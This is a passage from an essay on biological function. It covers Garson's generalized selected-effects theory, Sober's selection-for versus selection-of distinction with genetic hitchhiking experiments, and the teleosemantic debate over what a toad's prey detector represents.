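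Whether the restriction also excludes antibodies depends on how we word it. Antibodies are proteins that bind to foreign particles, and each antibody-producing white blood cell makes essentially one shape of them. Cells whose antibodies happen to fit an invader multiply, so the body comes to have many cells making a shape that the organism's ancestors may never have made. If only evolution by natural selection can give rise to functions, the new antibody has no function of its own. But the cells reproduce, so a theorist who counts selection within one body can grant the antibody a function while still requiring that things with functions belong to lineages. This won't work for the wiring of a single brain, because nerve cells and their connections mostly don't copy themselves.

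### Retention without copying

Garson thinks the requirement of copying is arbitrary and should be dropped. His generalized selected-effects theory, defended at length in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), defines a trait's function as an activity that caused its differential reproduction or retention within a population. The older theory already covered differential reproduction. In differential retention, one item lasts longer than another because of something it does, and neither has to leave offspring.

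In a young mammal's developing visual system, for example, nerve fibres carrying signals from the left and right eyes form synapses, the junctions across which nerve cells communicate, on many of the same cells. Roughly speaking, a synapse that is active when the receiving cell fires tends to grow stronger, while one whose activity doesn't match the cell's firing tends to weaken and disappear. If a kitten spends its early weeks with one eye closed, fibres from the open eye take over most of the cells that the two eyes would have shared.

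Suppose the kitten's right eye was open, and a synapse from it has survived on a certain cell while the competing synapse from the left eye has gone. Neither synapse reproduced. The survivor lasted because it was better at making the cell fire, and it affected the other's chances because a cell has limited room and resources for connections. On the generalized theory, it therefore has the function of passing signals from the right eye to this cell, and it malfunctions if disease later stops it from doing so. Natural selection may have favoured brains that wire themselves in this way, but it did not determine which eye's synapse would survive on this cell, and the function arose within the kitten's lifetime.

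Garson says that trial-and-error learning can also create new functions. An infant tries out different cries and finds that a piercing one is more likely to bring its father. The tendency to cry piercingly grows stronger at the expense of the others, and so acquires the function of attracting the father's attention. Parts of ecosystems and some social institutions might also acquire functions by outlasting others. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, find that the generalized theory would avoid some of the objections to applying selected-effects theories to ecology.

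Garson's main argument for the theory is that it explains why traits exist and how they can malfunction just as well as the older theory does, without requiring copying.

Brandon Conley replies that the older theory can already handle synapses, because on Millikan's definition a synapse can take its function from the brain-wiring mechanisms that produce it. Garson grants that this approach is powerful, but answers that requiring reproduction doesn't keep out unwanted cases. Mark Bedau argued that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection under certain conditions, yet a crystal that fails to split in two has not malfunctioned. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into certain gaps. Smooth bearings happen to fall into them more often and so come to predominate, but their smoothness doesn't seem to have a function.

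These examples show that the older theory has its own problems, but not that Conley is wrong about synapses. The two approaches give different results when selection within one body produces something harmful, such as an antibody that attacks healthy tissue. On the generalized theory, the antibody may have both the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and, because of selection inside this patient, the function of attacking the patient's own tissue. Harriet Fagerberg objects that this gives one trait conflicting norms. Garson finds the conflict interesting rather than embarrassing, and points out that the older theory permits it too, because selection can act at several levels. For example, sexual aggression in water striders may benefit an individual male while harming his group.

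This is a fair reply to a theorist who already accepts selection at several levels. But a doctor treating an autoimmune disease would normally say only that the antibody is doing what it should not. Under the generalized theory, the doctor can still say this, but the antibody is also performing a function. If antibodies get their functions from a mechanism that evolved to fight infection, this second claim is unnecessary, and Conley's view of this case seems stronger.

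### Rocks on a beach

Once copying is no longer required, the definition must rely on the phrase "within a population" to exclude the leak. A single leak is not a population, and although it has lasted a long time, it has not outlasted rivals whose prospects it affected. The same is true of the small rock in the stream and of one man's obesity.

A beach is a harder case because it has many rocks. Soft rocks wear away sooner than hard ones, so eventually only the hard ones remain. They seem to have been retained because they were hard, yet withstanding erosion is not the function of a rock's hardness, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first answered by borrowing the philosopher of biology Roberta Millstein's idea that members of a population affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, which he extended to their chances of persisting. How fast one rock on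 the beach erodes does not affect the others, so the rocks are not a population.

Neander then suggested piling up the rocks, so that the waves grind them together and the hard ones wear down the soft. Garson replied that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, whereas members of a population must interact with many others. But Peter Schulte pointed out that stones in a rockfall can smash into one another all the way down the mountain, and Conley proposed leaving rocks in a rock tumbler. Garson concedes that the requirement of many interactions does not exclude these cases.

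Bourrat (2021) questions the strategy itself, asking why functions should depend on Millstein's sense of "population" when biologists use the word in several senses. A conservationist who counts the wolves of Idaho, for example, need not ask whether they affect one another. Garson admits that he had not justified the choice, and now justifies it by appeal to realism. If an investigator could draw a population's boundaries anywhere, an item's function would depend partly on the investigator. Millstein's sense avoids this because whether one wolf affects another's chances does not depend on anybody's interests.

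That is a good reason to prefer interactions to lines on a map, but the biologist Richard Lewontin counted a case without interaction as natural selection. He described two strains of bacteria that grow at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. If functions require interaction, whatever makes one strain grow faster gains no function from that strain's success.

Bourrat also asks why we should not accept that the rocks have functions and treat them as an uninteresting case. Garson answers that biologists do not describe rocks as malfunctioning, so a definition that allows rocks to malfunction has probably picked out the wrong thing.

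Schulte's own remedy is to require competition. When two hungry mice run for the same food pellet, the faster one harms the slower by doing the very thing that benefits itself. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and even wears away a little itself. Garson thinks this account of competition is nearly right but too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking from it may harm others in the course of helping itself, yet it isn't competing with them, because competitors must compete for something. He also sees no reason to leave out cooperation, as when one animal helps another to reach the water. In his revised definition, the members of a population are individuals of the same type that affect one another's chances of persisting, surviving or reproducing by using a common resource in ways that affect one another's ability to use it.

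This excludes the tumbler, since rocks don't grind each other down by using up something they both need. It includes the synapses if they draw on limited supplies from the same cell. Learned behaviour is less clear, because an infant's different cries share no obvious resource, except perhaps the infant's time and breath.

The revised condition still lets in a version of Boorse's case. Suppose several hoses draw gas from one tank and all spring leaks. The largest leak lowers the pressure in the other hoses until they give off too little gas to stop anyone from sealing them. Only the largest leak survives, because it still knocks out anyone who comes near. The leaks are of the same type, use a common supply, and thereby affect one another's chances of persisting. Something similar happens when rain cuts small channels into a bare slope. The deeper channels capture water from their neighbours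 and cut deeper still, while the others dry up. Biologists are no more likely to assign a function to a channel's depth than to a rock's hardness.

Garson might answer that leaks don't really "use" gas and channels don't really "use" water, but he would then have to explain what using a resource involves and why a synapse does it. He could instead require the competing items to be parts of living things. That would exclude the leaks and the channels, but he would have to show that this requirement is less arbitrary than the copying requirement he set out to remove.

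## Hitchhiking mutations: what is selected and what it is selected for

Anyone who grounds functions in selection needs to distinguish the properties that made a trait spread from those that merely spread along with it. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew this distinction in 1984 using a toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010). The toy contains several discs, one above another, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom. Large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls start at the top. When somebody shakes the toy, the red balls stay there, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones fall to the bottom.

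The balls at the bottom are both small and green, but they got there because they are small. A small red ball would also have fallen through, but a large green one would not. In Sober's terms, there was selection of green balls but selection for smallness. "Selection of" applies to everything that came through the process. There is selection for a trait only if it causes organisms to survive and reproduce more successfully.

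The toy leaves out reproduction, and Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that it makes selection look like a filter. He imagines ten healthy birds that settle on an island with plenty of food. One pair digests food twice as fast as the others and so has more time to breed, and its genes become more common although every bird survives and breeds. Luque prefers a computer game in which balls copy themselves. Each blue ball makes two copies per generation and each red ball makes one, so one ball of each colour becomes 81 blue and 16 red after four rounds. The balls are all the same size, and Luque stipulates that their colour causes the difference in copying. There is selection for blueness without any filter, so Sober's distinction does not depend on the toy's filter.

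### A gene that does nothing

Versions of different genes can occur together, as size and colour do in the toy. Consider a large asexual population, in which offspring inherit a complete copy of one parent's genome. One percent of individuals carry A, a version of a gene that raises fitness by 10 percent. They also all carry B, a version of another gene that has no effect on fitness. The other individuals have the ordinary versions, a and b.

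The ratio of AB to ab individuals starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After 50 generations it is

(1/99) × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117.4/99 ≈ 1.19,

so about 54 percent of the population carries B. After 100 generations the figure is over 99 percent. B has nearly taken over while doing nothing.

Biologists call this genetic hitchhiking. Even a harmful mutation can hitchhike if its companion more than makes up for the harm. Finding a mutation in a lineage that has adapted therefore does not prove that the mutation was adaptive, as Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016) point out in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*.

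On the selected-effects theory, this history can give A a function but not B. B also has no function on the propensity and goal-contribution theories, since it does not improve an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing or serve any of its goals. On the causal-role theory, however, if B turned the organisms pink, it would have a function relative to an analysis of how they come to be pink, whether or not their colour mattered to them.

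### Separating drivers from passengers

A and B are equally common in every generation, so we can't tell that A is responsible by watching the population. We have to compare individuals that carry only one of the two mutations. Recombination, which shuffles the parents' genes, can produce such individuals in sexual species, but in an asexual population an experimenter has to make them.

Suppose Ab and aB individuals each start at 1 percent in separate populations of ab. If A is the cause, Ab will reach 54 percent after 50 generations and aB will stay at about 1 percent, apart from chance fluctuations. If each mutation instead raised fitness by 5 percent, the pair would have reached about 57 percent, which might be hard to tell from 54. Either mutation alone, however, would reach only about 10 percent. If neither spreads alone, the advantage depends on having both.

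*Improved Use of a Public Good Selects for the Evolution of Undifferentiated Multicellularity* describes experiments that separated hitchhiking mutations from those that helped yeast adapt to scarce sucrose. The researchers crossed each evolved strain with its ancestor, so that each spore received a random mixture of evolved and ancestral genes. They then selected the spores that showed the evolved trait and sequenced their pooled DNA. A mutation that gave a strong advantage should be in nearly all of these spores, whereas a hitchhiker should be in about half by chance. The researchers found 1,521 mutations in twelve evolved clones and identified only 80, about 5 percent, as probable causes of the adaptation. They had chosen a strain that mutates about once per cell division, so hitchhikers would probably make up a smaller share of the mutations in ordinary yeast.

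A later experiment, in *A Selective Bottleneck During Host Entry Drives the Evolution of New Legume Symbionts*, gave a very different proportion. Bacteria evolved to live in the root nodules of a legume, and their mutations swept through the population in groups called cohorts. Few bacteria get into a nodule, so a cohort might have spread by luck. To check, the researchers took 44 mutations from 14 cohorts and inserted them one at a time into a strain that already had all or nearly all of the earlier cohorts, because a mutation's effect can depend on which others are present. Each altered strain then competed with the unaltered one in living plants. Twenty-five mutations were beneficial, 16 were neutral and 3 were slightly harmful, so a cohort can evidently have several drivers.

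*Molecular Clock of Neutral Mutations in a Fitness-Increasing Evolutionary Process* describes a test on five mutations that spread together in the bacterium *E. coli*. The researchers built five strains by adding each mutation alone to a genome with none of them, and five more by reversing each alone in a genome with all five. The strains' growth rates showed that a mutation disabling *mutH*, a gene involved in repairing DNA, had hitchhiked on at least one of the others.

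This hitchhiker can contribute more to its own spread than B can, because disabling DNA repair raises the mutation rate. If a disabled repair gene causes the beneficial mutation it is then inherited with, the higher mutation rate is part of the reason the disabled gene spread, even though the gene did not directly improve growth. Whether this counts as selection for a high mutation rate depends on how direct a cause Sober's definition requires, which he does not specify.

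### One gene with two effects

A and B are different genes that are inherited together, an extreme case of linkage. In sexual species, genes close together on a chromosome are linked because recombination seldom separates them. Traits can also occur together because a single gene has several effects, which is called pleiotropy.

Sober suggests testing two correlated genes by knocking out one, then the other, then both. This can show which of two linked genes matters, but knocking out a pleiotropic gene removes all its effects at once, so the experimenter has to interfere with the effects themselves. For hearts, Sober proposes asking how animals would fare if their hearts thumped without pumping, or pumped with the sound muffled.

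A letter in the London Review of Books suggests a similar test for polar bears, whose fur is both white and warm. If dyeing the fur green made no difference to the bears' survival or reproduction, that would be evidence that the fur was selected for its warmth and that its whiteness was a by-product. Dye could not separate selection for being white from selection for matching the snow, because green fur is not white and does not match the snow. This problem of how to describe a single effect arises again with the toad's prey detector.

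With linkage, one gene may have a function while its neighbour has none, whereas with pleiotropy, some effects of a single gene are functions and others are not. The heart is like the pleiotropic gene, since the same organ both pumps blood and makes a thumping sound.

### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument

If there were no difference between selection for pumping and selection for thumping, the selected-effects theory would give no reason to call one rather than the other the heart's function. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued something close to this in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*, which developed Fodor's earlier essay *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*. They accept that species evolved from common ancestors, but doubt that natural selection explains how.

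Sober reconstructs their main argument as follows. Let T and T* be traits that occur in exactly the same members of a population.

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain statements about what would have happened must be true, such as that T would have spread and T* would not if the two had come apart.
2. Such statements can be true only if natural selection has a mind or there are laws about which traits selection favours.
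3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.
5. Therefore, it is false that there is selection for T but not for T*.

The second premise relies on a contrast with breeding. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got animals with floppy ears and curly tails. We can ask breeders which traits they were breeding for, but we can't do the same with natural selection because it has no intentions.

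The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher read the book as denying that there is any fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success. In *What Darwin Got Wrong: Update for the Paperback Edition*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call that view preposterous. They agree that there is such a fact and that experiments can discover it, but they argue that the theory of natural selection cannot account for it. In their view, selection responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and two traits that always occur together are equally correlated with fitness.

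Block and Kitcher answer that the distinction is causal. If dark moths leave more offspring because birds overlook them, there is selection for dark colour. A trait that always accompanies dark colour but makes no difference to reproduction is a free rider. No extra mechanism is needed to distinguish the two. Sober agrees, because he defines selection for a trait as that trait's causing greater reproductive success.

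Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that this definition makes the theory empty, because explaining a trait's reproductive success by selection for it would be like explaining why John is unmarried by saying that he is a bachelor. But biologists cite selection for a trait mainly to explain why it became common. A's effect on fitness in each generation helps to cause A's frequency after 50 generations, which is a separate fact. The same effect explains why B became common, although there was no selection for B. Both explanations still hold under this definition.

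Sober also challenges Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's claim that there are no laws, which they defend by pointing out that whether a trait is useful depends heavily on circumstances. Sober replies that the gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and everything else, yet there are laws of gravity. His biological example is Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose that mating is random, every offspring has one mother and one father, and raising a son takes as many resources as raising a daughter. If males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters, since the average daughter will have more offspring than the average son. The model covers populations that have never existed as well as those that have, so it supports statements about what would happen.

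Sober thinks that such models, carefully stated, are true a priori, meaning we can know them without observation. Some philosophers would therefore refuse to call them laws. If they are right, the second premise is false, because something other than a law or a mind can support the statements in question. If a priori models do count as laws, the fourth premise is false.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity needs only masses and distances, whereas laws of evolution would need a variable for every kind of creature and every kind of environment. They note that more than ten thousand species share Central Park. This is a good reason to doubt that a single law specifies which traits are fit everywhere. But it does not count against Fisher's model, which applies to any species that meets its conditions, and their argument requires that there be no laws of evolution at all.

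They also object to the toy, because what a sieve sorts for depends on the user's aims. A cook sieving flour wants the small particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober accepts that somebody must stipulate whether reaching the bottom counts as success, but the toy sorts by size and not by colour either way. Natural selection requires no such stipulation, because success consists in surviving and reproducing.

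### A trait that never had a rival

To distinguish selection for a trait from selection of it, selected-effects theorists have to rely on the causal roles that traits had in ancestors, though they don't always notice this. Buller's (1998) example, in *Etiological Theories of Function*, is the polar bear's coat, which is heavy as well as warm. Biologists measure a trait's fitness by averaging the fitness of the individuals that have it. The bears with warm coats are the bears with heavy coats, so the two averages are identical. To say that there was selection for warmth, we have to work out how warmth helped bears survive and breed. Buller points out that this is a functional analysis of Cummins's kind, with fitness as the capacity to be explained.

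Buller then asks whether it needs anything more. He finds that etiological theorists have been defending two different theories without noticing. On what he calls the strong theory, a trait has the function of producing an effect only if:

1. the trait is hereditary;
2. it contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by producing that effect; and
3. there was selection for the trait, over alternatives, because it produced that effect.

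The weak theory, which Buller prefers, requires only the first two conditions. It still excludes hitchhikers, because B is hereditary but never contributed to any organism's fitness.

The second condition also excludes some genes that spread through their own effects. The segregation distorter, a gene in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, disables sperm that carry the other version of the gene. In a male with one copy of the distorter, 95 to 99 percent of the working sperm carry it, but a male with two copies is sterile or dies before he can breed. The distorter spreads because it disables those sperm, yet biologists do not call that its function. Peter Godfrey-Smith concluded that a trait with a function must also have helped the larger system that contains it, and Buller builds this requirement into both theories.

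The strong and weak theories disagree about traits that never had an alternative. Buller imagines a hereditary trait that helps make eggs or sperm, in a species where no mutation ever produced an alternative to it. Without variation there was no selection for the trait, so on the strong theory it has no function, even though no member of the species could have reproduced without it. On the weak theory its function is to help make eggs or sperm. The theories disagree in the same way if alternatives did arise but never in the same environment as the trait, since any difference in success might then be due to the environments.

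The parts of complex traits raise the same difficulty. Suppose selection favoured one version of an organ over others, but one component was identical in all of them. On the strong theory, the organ has a function but the component has none, although the organ could not work without it. Buller thinks such cases exist. Studies in the wild have found selection acting on many traits of bodily form, but on very few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones, probably because those vary much less.

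A defender of the strong theory has a good reply, which Buller does not consider. Mutations often damage genes, and a damaged version of an essential trait competes, if only briefly, with the working version. Animals whose mutations stopped them from making sperm left no offspring, which is selection for the working version. Physiological traits may vary so little precisely because selection keeps removing the damaged versions. In a large population with a long history, it would be remarkable if mutation had never damaged a trait that it could damage. The strong theory therefore denies functions to far fewer traits than Buller suggests, though it still makes a trait's function depend on whether some past members of the population were born without it.

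The weak theory must avoid the opposite fault of assigning functions too freely. A flying fish has to return to the water to survive, and its weight brings it down, but the biologist George Williams thought it absurd to call this a function of its weight. Buller agrees, and argues that having some weight or other is not hereditary in the relevant sense, because no mutation could produce a weightless fish. A particular weight is hereditary, and it could have a function if it affected how long the fish glides. So the weak theory requires that a trait could have had a rival, even if it never did.

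Etiological theories were meant to explain why a trait is there, and dropping the requirement that the trait had actual rivals might seem to give up that explanation. Buller replies, as Cummins did, that selection does not explain why any one animal has a trait. Neander argues that it can. If a trait needs three mutations and selection has already spread the first two, the third is much more likely to arise in an animal that has the other two. Buller answers that this makes all three more likely to appear together somewhere in the population, but no more likely to do so in one particular individual than in another.

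The weak theory does not depend on how this argument is settled. Even if nothing ever competed with the trait that helps to make eggs and sperm, each generation exists because that trait worked in the one before. The trait's past effects therefore explain why it is still around.

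## The toad's prey detector: how precisely selection fixes a function

Sober's distinction separates pumping from thumping because only pumping helped ancestral animals survive. It is less useful when several descriptions of what a part does each name something that helped. The usual example is the part of a frog's or toad's visual system that triggers snapping at prey.

### What makes the frog's cells fire

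Frogs hunt by sight and pursue only things that move. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog surrounded by motionless food will starve, but will leap at any object that has the size and movement of an insect or worm. Earlier researchers had tested the retina mainly with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues wanted to use a wider range of stimuli, including the sorts of things a frog would eat or flee from.

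They laid each frog on a cork platform with one eye facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, and moved small objects around the inner surface with a magnet held outside. An electrode recorded from fibres in the optic nerve, or from their endings in the optic tectum, the frog's main visual area. The fibres fell into four groups. One responded to sharp edges whether or not they moved, another only to moving edges, and a third to dimming light. The fourth group, the "net convexity detectors", responded to small dark objects with curved edges or corners.

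A convexity detector did not respond to the straight edge of a large dark object, or to a change in general lighting. If a small object entered its field of view and stopped there, the detector kept firing until a moment of darkness interrupted it. In one test the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, and the detector did not respond. It fired vigorously when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

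Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", which gave the same cells two names, one from geometry and one from the frog's diet. Philosophers still argue about which kind of description is right. The frogs lay still during the recordings, so the results show what makes the fibres fire but not whether their firing makes a frog snap at prey.

### Worms and antiworms

The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert took up that question in the common toad. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, compared toads' behaviour with the activity of their nerve cells. The researchers moved a black square with sides of 2.5 millimetres across a white background, then lengthened it in steps to as much as 25 millimetres. When they stretched it along its direction of movement, it resembled a crawling worm. When they stretched it at right angles to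 its movement, they called it an "antiworm".

The researchers counted how often each of 20 toads turned towards the stripe. The toads preferred worms, and the longer an antiworm was, the less often they turned towards it. The researchers also recorded how six classes of cell responded to the same shapes, and scored both toads and cells by the formula

D = (R_W − R_A) / (R_W + R_A),

where R_W is the average response to a stripe presented as a worm and R_A the average response to the same stripe presented as an antiworm. If a toad turned 30 times a minute towards the worm and 10 times towards the antiworm, D would be 20/40, or 0.5. A toad that responded only to the worm would score 1.

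All six classes of cell matched the toads' behaviour equally well when the stripes were worms, with a correlation of 0.9. With antiworms, the correlation was only 0.2 for one class in the thalamic-pretectal region of the brain, but 0.8 for the best class in the retina and 0.9 for a class in the tectum called T5(2). Each correlation rests on only five stripe lengths, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 is weak evidence that the tectal cells matter more.

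Experiments on freely moving toads are more convincing. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert describes a T5(2) cell whose firing rose steeply when a worm-like stripe came into view. The toad turned towards the stripe shortly after the firing peaked. An antiworm produced only one or two impulses, and the toad did not move. In *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads*, Schürg-Pfeiffer also reports that these cells fire before a toad turns or snaps, and that their peak firing rate depends on the animal's motivation and attention.

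Ewert also electrically stimulated the layer that contains these cells, which set off prey-catching when no prey was present. When he destroyed part of the pretectal thalamus, which normally inhibits the cells, neither the cells nor the toad responded differently to worm and antiworm any longer, and the toad treated every moving object as prey. These results are strong evidence that the cells help to cause snapping, though Ewert thinks that a small population of them probably acts together with other types of cell.

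The evidence that selection shaped the toad's preference for worm-like things is indirect, because none of these experiments measured whether snapping at them helps toads survive. Young toads have the preference as soon as they metamorphose, before they have caught anything, whereas tadpoles, which are vegetarian, don't have it. It is strong in the common toad, which hunts on land, and weakest in water frogs. Ewert considers it conceivable that responding to objects extended crosswise was a disadvantage, and that evolution therefore preserved the inhibitory connections. The philosophers in the dispute assume some history of this sort.

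### The pellet

Suppose somebody rolls a small lead pellet past a hungry toad, and the toad snaps it up. Philosophers usually simplify the stimulus to "small, dark and moving" and the prey to flies. On that simplified story, the detector helped the toad's ancestors because it responded to small, dark, moving things, which were often flies, which were food. We could therefore describe its function in three ways:

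- If its function is to detect small, dark, moving things, it has made no error, because the pellet is one.
- If its function is to detect flies, it has made an error.
- If its function is to detect food, it has also made an error, but it would not have done so if the pellet had been an edible beetle.

The same problem arises in reverse when a toad ignores a motionless fly. This is an error if the detector's function is to detect flies or food, but not if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things.

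The dispute matters to philosophers of mind because many of them hope to explain mental representation in terms of biological function. On teleosemantic theories, what a mental state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Such a theory needs to explain misrepresentation, as when someone mistakes crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. If functions cannot determine whether a toad has misrepresented a pellet, they may not determine whether a person has misrepresented something either.

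Fodor made this objection in 1990, long before his wider attack on natural selection. Suppose that in the frog's ancestral habitat all the flies were small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things were flies. Then snapping at one was exactly as beneficial as snapping at the other. Fodor argued that we may therefore describe the detector's function either way, and that a function that depends on how we choose to describe it cannot give a mental state its content.

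Kim Sterelny and Millikan replied that Sober's distinction applies here too, and that there was selection only for the property that helped to cause success. This has become the standard reply. Fodor later turned to properties that cannot occur separately even in principle, such as having three sides and having three angles. But if two such properties have all the same effects, there is a good case for calling them one property under two descriptions, in which case there could not be selection for one and not the other.

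The standard reply still doesn't settle what the toad's detector is for. In her survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander points out that the frog's prey-catching depended on both kinds of property. The fly's size, darkness and movement set off the snap, and its nutrients fed the frog, so neither kind of property merely accompanied the other. The difficulty would remain even if many small, dark, moving things in the ancestral habitat had been inedible.

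Neander illustrates the general problem with an imaginary gene that changes the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin, so its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can therefore climb to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Being better fed makes it more resistant to disease, better at escaping predators and more attractive to mates. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects, so a theory that counts only one of them as the function needs a further rule for choosing which.

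### What the tongue needs

Millikan determines what a signal represents by looking at the system that uses it, which she calls its consumer. The consumer of the frog's visual signal is the prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog. She then asks what had to be true on the past occasions when using the signal helped this system to spread. The frog benefited only if there was food where it snapped, so the presence of a small, dark, moving thing was not enough. Millikan concludes that the signal represents frog food.

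The snap at the pellet is then an error, though no part of the toad need have malfunctioned. The eye, the brain and the tongue may all have worked exactly as they do in a successful hunt, but a condition in the world on which their success depends was missing. The signal can represent food even if most small, dark, moving things are inedible, provided that snapping at them brought in food often enough to explain why the system spread.

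Looking at the consumer alone does not remove the ambiguity. As Neander observes, we can describe the system that turns the frog as turning it towards food or towards small, dark, moving things. Millikan's answer depends more on asking what conditions success requires, and critics think this includes too many conditions in what the signal represents. A frog may die if it eats an infected fly, or if it snaps at a healthy fly with a crow nearby. If the signal represents whatever had to be true for the frog to benefit, it seems to represent uninfected food with no crow nearby.

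Millikan can exclude permanent conditions such as gravity and oxygen, because she counts only conditions that normally vary with the signal. Infection is harder to exclude this way, since some flies carry it and others don't. She could reply that the signal never varied regularly with infection, but then she would have to explain what kind of regularity is required and why the signal's variation with food meets that requirement.

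Paul Pietroski's objection involves imaginary creatures called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red, and that they enjoy. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see something red, such as the sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the brain state therefore represents an absence of snorf and not red. But these kimu may never have seen a snorf and may be unable to recognise one, and if somebody plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them.

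Millikan accepts this result. She distinguishes what causes a representation from what it represents, and asks how a tortoise could otherwise think there is food in a certain direction, since nobody can see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to look at something red. That may be true of the climb, but it makes the walk towards the flag hard to understand, whereas a liking for red explains both. In 2024 Millikan complained that the large literature on the frogs had spread a simplistic picture of her kind of theory.

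### What the detector can respond to

Neander begins with the system that produces the signal. Such a system can have what she calls a response function, the function of being caused by one thing to do another. The frog's visual system changes its state in response to things that are small, dark and moving, and selection favoured it for doing so. It has never been sensitive to nutrients. A pellet and a fly of the same size, shade and movement affect it in the same way. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had, so responding to nutrients is not the system's function.

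On this view, the toad makes no visual error when it snaps at the pellet. Selection favoured the response because small, dark, moving things were often nutritious, but the signal does not represent that fact. The same reasoning excludes infections and crows, and it allows that the kimu sees red.

Neander argues that the detector's function is to respond to the small, dark, moving thing, although it does so only by responding to the light that reaches the eye. The rule might seem to imply that its function is to respond to patterns of light instead. But on her account, selection favoured responding to the light because this was how the system responded to the moving thing, and not the other way round. The same argument cannot show that the function is to respond to the thing's nutrients, because it applies only to properties the system responded to, and the system did not respond to nutrients.

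Errors are still possible on Neander's account. Ewert's toads with damage to the pretectal thalamus tried to catch every moving thing, and Neander notes that a frog with similar damage will attack an experimenter's hand or its own limbs. In these cases, the signal occurs in response to something it is not supposed to respond to. This fits the ordinary distinction between an animal that has met something deceptive and one with a damaged brain.

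Neander also argues that her answer suits the science of vision better, because scientists explain how a visual system picks out an object's visible features before they credit it with representing invisible ones. Although Ewert calls the T5(2) cells "prey detectors", his "prey" is much closer to Neander's "small, dark and moving" than to Millikan's "food". He prefers this name to "worm detectors" because the cells respond to other shapes as well, and he defines the prey category by the shapes that toads try to catch. The category therefore includes a strip of black card, although no toad could live on card.

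The toad experiments also suggest that "the detector" has more than one part. A convexity detector in the frog's retina responds to small dark objects, while the T5(2) cells in the toad's tectum distinguish a stripe moving lengthwise from the same stripe moving broadside. If function depends on what a part responds to, these cells have different functions, even though both help the animal feed.

Neander meant this account only for perception. It could not explain how a thought can be about tomorrow, for example, because tomorrow has not yet caused anything. This limits the account as a theory of the mind but doesn't count against what it implies about toads.

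### Several answers or none

Nicholas Agar combines the candidates, so that the frog's signal represents small, dark, moving food. Responding to the pellet is then an error because the pellet is not food, and ignoring a motionless fly does not count as a miss. This content includes every property that helped cause the detector's success, but neither the detector's sensitivity nor the frog's need for food would have given the signal that content alone.

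Goode and Griffiths argued in 1995 that philosophers should not use Sober's distinction to choose between the descriptions, because descriptions of one selection process at different levels complement one another. On their view, the detector can have both the function of responding to small, dark, moving things and the function of getting food by doing so. When it responds to the pellet, it performs the first function but not the second. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that both the argument they attacked and their criticism of it misuse Sober's analysis.

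Goode and Griffiths seem right that the descriptions are compatible, whatever Sober's distinction can do. Biologists already assess a single response in both ways. When a black stripe moves lengthwise across a white background, toads snap at its front end. When a white stripe moves across a black background, they snap at its back end, and usually miss. Ewert points out that the second response fails as a way of catching prey. In terms of visual physiology, however, the toad aims at the same thing both times, the place where light changes to dark. The two assessments do not conflict, and biologists understand the toad better with both than with only one.

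The levels do differ when we ask what has malfunctioned. A healthy heart in an animal with blocked arteries may pump without supplying the tissues. Supplying the tissues is part of why selection favoured hearts, but a doctor would look for the fault in the arteries. Similarly, a toad that swallows a pellet gets no meal, but its detector is not defective. We need the whole chain of effects to explain why toads have detectors, but only the first step, the one Neander picks out, to decide whether a detector is defective.

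This leaves a difficulty for theories of representation. A detector can succeed at one level and fail at another, but if its signal has a single content, that content must be either true or false of the pellet. Price proposed principles meant to give each trait one correct function. Berent Enç agreed with her that functions must be determinate if any teleosemantic theory is to succeed, but raised problems for her principles. If Enç is right on both points, these theories still need a way to make functions determinate. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga also finds the existing solutions inadequate and offers one based on explanation. In *Frogs recognize prey*, Withrington (2024) proposes another that combines causes with behaviour.

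Other philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, deny that the frog's signal needs determinate content. David Papineau thinks that content is indeterminate in any creature without distinct beliefs and desires. Bergman (2021) accepts indeterminacy for simple signals but argues that it does not spread to human beliefs. If the signal's content is indeterminate, there is no fact about whether the toad has misrepresented the pellet. That is easier to accept for a toad than for a person, because a person can check whether something is edible and can want food without wanting to chase small dark objects.

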